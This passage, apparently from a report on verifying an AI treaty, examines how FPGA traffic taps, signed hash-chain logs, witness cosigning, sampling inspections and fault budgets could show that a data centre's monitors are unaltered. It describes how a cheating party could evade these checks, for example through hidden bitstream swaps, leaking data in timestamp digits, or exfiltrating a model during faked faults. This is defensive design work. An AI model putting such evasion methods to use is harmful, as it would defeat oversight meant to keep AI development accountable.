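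The comparison can't cover every bit, since a working design changes the contents of its own memories. AMD's *Bitstream Verify and Readback for FPGAs and MPSoCs* (2026) explains that the software uses a mask file that specifies which bits to skip. All five approvers should generate the mask themselves, because P could hide a change in any skipped bit. They need a separate check for memories that hold fixed data, such as tables that the warden uses.

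An encrypted bitstream on these chips contains commands that disable readback until someone resets the chip or cuts its power, either of which would also clear the configuration. Treaty parties can avoid this by leaving the bitstream unencrypted, since P and Q both have the file anyway.

Whether readback can be trusted also depends on how the data leave the chip. AMD's *Verification and Readback* (2025) describes a check through JTAG, but the approvers will have closed that port. The remaining routes run through the static region or the manufacturer's firmware. A false static region could return a stored copy of version 7, just as it could return a stored hash. On Versal chips, readback is a service of AMD's firmware, and AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal Adaptive SoC* (2025) warns that this firmware didn't check whether a processor requesting such a service was allowed to use the memory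 specified in the request.

P also objects to readback, because the skipped bits may contain customers' traffic. The tap should therefore apply the mask inside the chip and send out only a hash of the remaining bits, mixed with the challenge.

### Showing that nothing else ran

Frequent attestation leaves less time for a quick swap. Usama and colleagues calculate that checks should be no further apart than the time an attacker needs to insert a change and use it. If P needs 0.64 seconds to load a hostile design and 10 seconds to send out what it wants, Q would have to check about every 10.6 seconds. Across 1,200 taps, that means nearly 10 million challenges a day, each requiring a full measurement.

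A chain of hashes would take much less computation. Each day the tap could pick a secret number, hash it 86,400 times, and announce the final value in a signed report. Every second after that, it reveals the value one step earlier in the chain. Q can check each value by hashing it once, but nobody without the secret can calculate the next one. The tap keeps the secret only in memory that a reload erases, so if P loads another design, the tap can't continue the sequence, and Q notices within seconds.

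This method also gives the tap little room to hide messages, because only one value is valid each second. The tap could still hide something in its choice of secret, but only once a day. The sequence doesn't prove that the whole chip is unchanged, since a partial reconfiguration could replace another region and leave the secret in place. Q depends on the static region's control of the configuration port for that assurance. P might also find a way to read the secret out of a running chip.

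A boot counter gives a second record of restarts. The first-stage design adds one to it at every start, before loading anything else, and includes the count in each report. Some AMD chips have 128 spare fuse bits that an owner can use as a maintenance log, enough for more than ten years of monthly restarts at one bit each. Once the bits run out, the tap should no longer start, because otherwise P could use them up on purpose and make later restarts uncounted. The counter would not record a hostile design that bypassed the first-stage design, but the interrupted hash chain would still show that something had happened.

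Records of human access can fill some of the remaining gaps. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring who enters a data centre, which devices they touch, and the taps' cabling. If a tap sends nothing for 11 seconds while nobody is near it, a power fault or a remote attack is more likely than a swapped board.

### Building the log

Each tap should add one entry to a shared log every day, and another whenever it starts or changes configuration. An entry would contain the tap's serial number, an entry number, the boot count, the hashes of the manifest and of each region's configuration, and the hash of the tap's previous entry. The tap would sign the whole entry. Because of the previous entry's hash, altering an old entry would break every later link.

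The numbers reveal omissions. Here is part of a hypothetical record for tap 417:

| Entry number | Boot count | Event | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 790 | 5 | Daily report | 6 |
| 791 | 6 | Start after update | 7 |
| 792 | 6 | Daily report | 7 |
| 793 | 8 | Start | 7 |

The entries are consecutive, but the boot count jumps from 6 to 8. The tap started once without reporting, and P has to explain why. One innocent possibility is that the power supply failed halfway through a start.

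One entry per day for each of 1,200 devices adds up to 1,200 × 365 × 10 = 4.38 million entries over ten years. The log's operator arranges them in a Merkle tree so that checking one entry doesn't require downloading them all. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until a single hash remains, called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

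The operator proves that an entry is in the tree by supplying the hashes needed to recalculate the root. With eight entries, a proof for entry 3 consists of the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 4.38 million entries is between 2^22 and 2^23, a proof takes at most 23 hashes of 32 bytes, or 736 bytes. The operator can add another four million entries for starts and updates before a proof needs a 24th hash. A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

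### Giving P and Q the same history

A Merkle tree doesn't stop the operator from keeping two trees, each consistent with itself. The operator could show Q one in which version 6 ended on 8 March, and show the taps in P another that contains a secret extension.

The web's certificate system has had to deal with this problem. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to a particular website. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google's sites. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, in which certificate authorities submit certificates to public Merkle-tree logs, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. Major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. That evidence is normally a signed promise from the log's operator to add the certificate, often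 within a day, so a false certificate may work for a while before anyone can see it in the log. A browser also can't easily check whether a log shows everyone the same tree.

Syta and colleagues (2016) designed CoSi to close that second gap by having a group of independent witnesses sign each statement before anyone accepts it. A client can check the joint signature without contacting anyone, which matters here because P controls all of the tap's connections. In their tests, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds. CHAINIAC, by Nikitin and colleagues (2017), applies the idea to software updates. Before signing a release, its witnesses check that enough developers have signed it, and they rebuild the program from its source. CHAINIAC also links releases in both directions, so a device that has missed several can verify the path to the latest one.

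For the taps, witnesses would sign each new root after checking that the new tree extends the last one they signed. The first-stage design would accept a manifest only if it came with a proof of inclusion under a signed root. P could then run a secretly signed extension of version 6 only if it also appeared in the log, where Q would see it.

Suppose there are 15 witnesses and each root needs ten signatures. To support two conflicting histories, at least 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 witnesses would have to sign both. Blocking the log would take 15 − 10 + 1 = 6 refusals. If the five approvers were the only witnesses and four had to sign, two refusals would stop an extension that needs only three approvals. Adding outside witnesses, such as universities or standards bodies in several countries, avoids giving the approvers this extra veto. The witnesses wouldn't judge whether an update was wise, so they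 would have little legitimate reason to refuse. Fifteen witnesses are also few enough to use separate ML-DSA signatures, which are quantum-resistant, unlike CoSi's combined signatures.

### Fixing the time of an entry

A log also has to show when things happened. If each tap puts the time in its own entries, a sabotaged tap can hide data in the digits. In a time given to the nanosecond, the fraction of a second holds about 30 bits. A tap that added such a time to 1,000 traffic hashes a second could therefore leak up to 30 kilobits a second, and P couldn't prove that the digits were wrong.

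Cankaya and colleagues have both parties record when they receive each hash. The optical splitter delivers the two copies almost simultaneously, so their records should agree. Cankaya and colleagues treat precise timestamps elsewhere in the outgoing traffic as unverifiable data, which the treaty's rules would have to limit.

The same method works for the log. If P and Q generate a challenge at 12:00:00 and both receive the answer at 12:00:02, the tap must have signed the answer within those two seconds, because it couldn't have received the challenge earlier. If the witnesses sign a root containing the entry at 12:05, nobody can later claim that the entry was added after 12:05. Q's clock could be wrong, or Q could lie about the time, but P's record and the witnesses' signatures would reveal a difference of more than a few seconds. The tap needs its own clock only to enforce expiry dates and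 never has to report the time.

### What the log reveals about a data centre

The entries reveal more than version numbers. Restarts show when a site lost power or had maintenance, and new serial numbers show where P is adding capacity. A military planner might use a cluster of outages at one site to work out which power line to attack.

Traffic hashes could also reveal customer demand. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs can send 200 million tokens a second, each in its own packet. At 200 packets per hash, the tap would send a million hashes a second. If that rate fell to 400,000 overnight, Q could infer that demand had fallen by 60%. The configuration log should therefore contain no traffic hashes or counts. Sending hashes at a constant rate, with dummy packets when traffic is light, would also hide the pattern from Q.

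The witnesses need even less information than Q. They need to see only the hash of each entry, while P and Q keep the entries themselves. However, an entry has few possible contents, so a witness could hash every plausible combination of version and boot count until one matched. Adding a jointly generated 128-bit random number to each entry prevents this. Manifests should stay readable to all five approvers, because otherwise a secret extension could be logged without their noticing.

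P could also ask to delay Q's access to the reason for a restart, but not the notice that a restart took place. A week's delay would protect most operational details and still leave time for an investigation.

### Inspecting a sample of taps

Every record so far comes from equipment inside P's or Q's buildings, so both sides will want to examine some of the taps themselves. Suppose a cheat has altered 12 of the 1,200 taps. If inspectors examine n taps chosen at random, the chance that they miss all 12 is C(1188, n) / C(1200, n), the share of possible samples that contain no altered tap. This falls just below 5% at n = 264, so inspectors must examine about 264 taps for a 95% chance of finding at least one that was altered.

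At 15 minutes a tap, 264 inspections take 66 hours, not counting travel. The number of inspections needed depends heavily on how many taps the cheat has altered. If only one were altered, finding it with 95% confidence would take 1,140 inspections, but if 60 were altered, about 57 inspections would be enough to find one. If Q suspects only P, it can ignore its own 600 taps, and 132 inspections in P would find one of 12 altered taps with the same confidence.

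A lower chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. Cankaya applies a model from cryptography in which a cheat wants above all to stay hidden, and holds back when the probability of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. If P would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain, a 10% chance of detection would make cheating a net loss on average, and that takes only 11 inspections out of 1,200. But nobody can measure these losses and gains reliably, and P may value a lead in AI more than Q assumes.

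Inspectors could also spread the work over a year. If they examined 22 taps a month, drawn afresh from all 1,200, they would have a 93% chance of finding at least one of 12 taps that stayed altered all year. Excluding taps already examined would raise the chance to 95%, but P would then know which taps it could safely alter for the rest of the year, so drawing from all 1,200 every month seems better.

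This assumes that inspectors recognize an altered tap. They have a fair chance of spotting a replaced board, an extra memory chip or a broken seal, but almost no chance of spotting a hostile bitstream that P can remove in under a second. Short notice therefore matters, and P and Q should jointly choose the sites at random on the day of the inspection. Cankaya's list for occasional inspection includes the analogue parts that both sides rely on, any seals, and whether the prover, the verifier or someone else made each device.

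### Resolving a disputed entry

Suppose that on 9 May tap 417 responds to a challenge with a measurement that matches no approved version. P blames a cosmic ray, and Q suspects a hostile design.

P could well be right. Darvishi (2026) explains in *GRACIDIT* that a chance upset in configuration memory can change a lookup table or a connection, and that the error may persist until someone rewrites the affected frame. Some upsets connect unused wiring to a live signal, which slows the signal without changing the logic. Earlier tests that Darvishi cites measured delays of 29 to 151 picoseconds from a single change. A tap with this fault would fail a readback check. It would still hash every packet correctly unless the slower signal arrived too late, which might occasionally produce a wrong hash.

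The number of differing bits helps distinguish an accidental upset from tampering. A single upset usually changes one bit or a few neighbouring ones, whereas a substituted design would probably differ in thousands of places. But one bit can be enough for sabotage, for example by turning an OR gate into an exclusive-OR gate, so investigators would have to work out what the changed bit does and whether a cheat would have wanted that effect.

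Cankaya warns that detection no longer deters cheating if P can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction. He also warns that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if Q treats every bug as a violation, and he cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example. He proposes testing the system before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

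Those tests would let the parties set a fault budget, an agreed number of unexplained faults that triggers no accusation. If testing showed one such fault per tap every five years, P's 600 taps would average ten a month. If the faults are independent, an honest P would have more than 18 in only 0.7% of months. It would still exceed a limit of 18 at least once in about one year out of 12, so exceeding the limit should lead to an investigation rather than a punishment.

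The budget should limit both the number of faults and the total time for which taps can't account for their traffic, with the time limit set at perhaps a few seconds a month for the whole country. If only the number were limited, a cheating P with ten real faults a month could add eight false ones without exceeding it. If each false fault let a hostile design run for ten seconds on a 100 Gb/s link, P could send out 125 GB each time, or a one-terabyte AI model in a month. Faults that cluster at one site, or just after a large training run, deserve investigation even when the totals are low.

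The parties could agree on steps like these for a single disputed entry:

1. Within a minute, the tap answers a second challenge. If the answer is correct, the parties count the first one as a fault and keep both in the log.
2. If the second answer is also wrong, the tap blocks its link. P's staff leave the power on, because a restart would erase the configuration that investigators need to see.
3. Within a day, P feeds the tap's readback data into the jointly trusted evaluation environment. It reports how many bits differ and in which regions, without showing Q any traffic.
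4. Within a week, a joint team replaces the FPGA module and examines the old one, its boot memory and its fuses. P may first insist on erasing memories that held customer data.
5. Q selects other taps at the same site for inspection, and challenges a larger sample of the traffic that tap 417 recorded before the fault.
6. By a fixed date, R, S and T decide whether the evidence points to an error or to a breach.

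The second step goes against a technician's first instinct, which is to restart faulty equipment. The chip's background scan may also repair a flipped bit before anyone can examine it, so the tap should log each repair and its frame address. Readback in the third step still passes through equipment that may be compromised, so the later steps rely on the hardware and on traffic recorded elsewhere.

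Even these steps may not settle whether the cause was error or malice, because a single flipped bit can look the same whether radiation or an engineer caused it. The parties could count such a case against P's fault budget without accusing anyone, which would give P a reason to keep its taps in good order and help find the cause.
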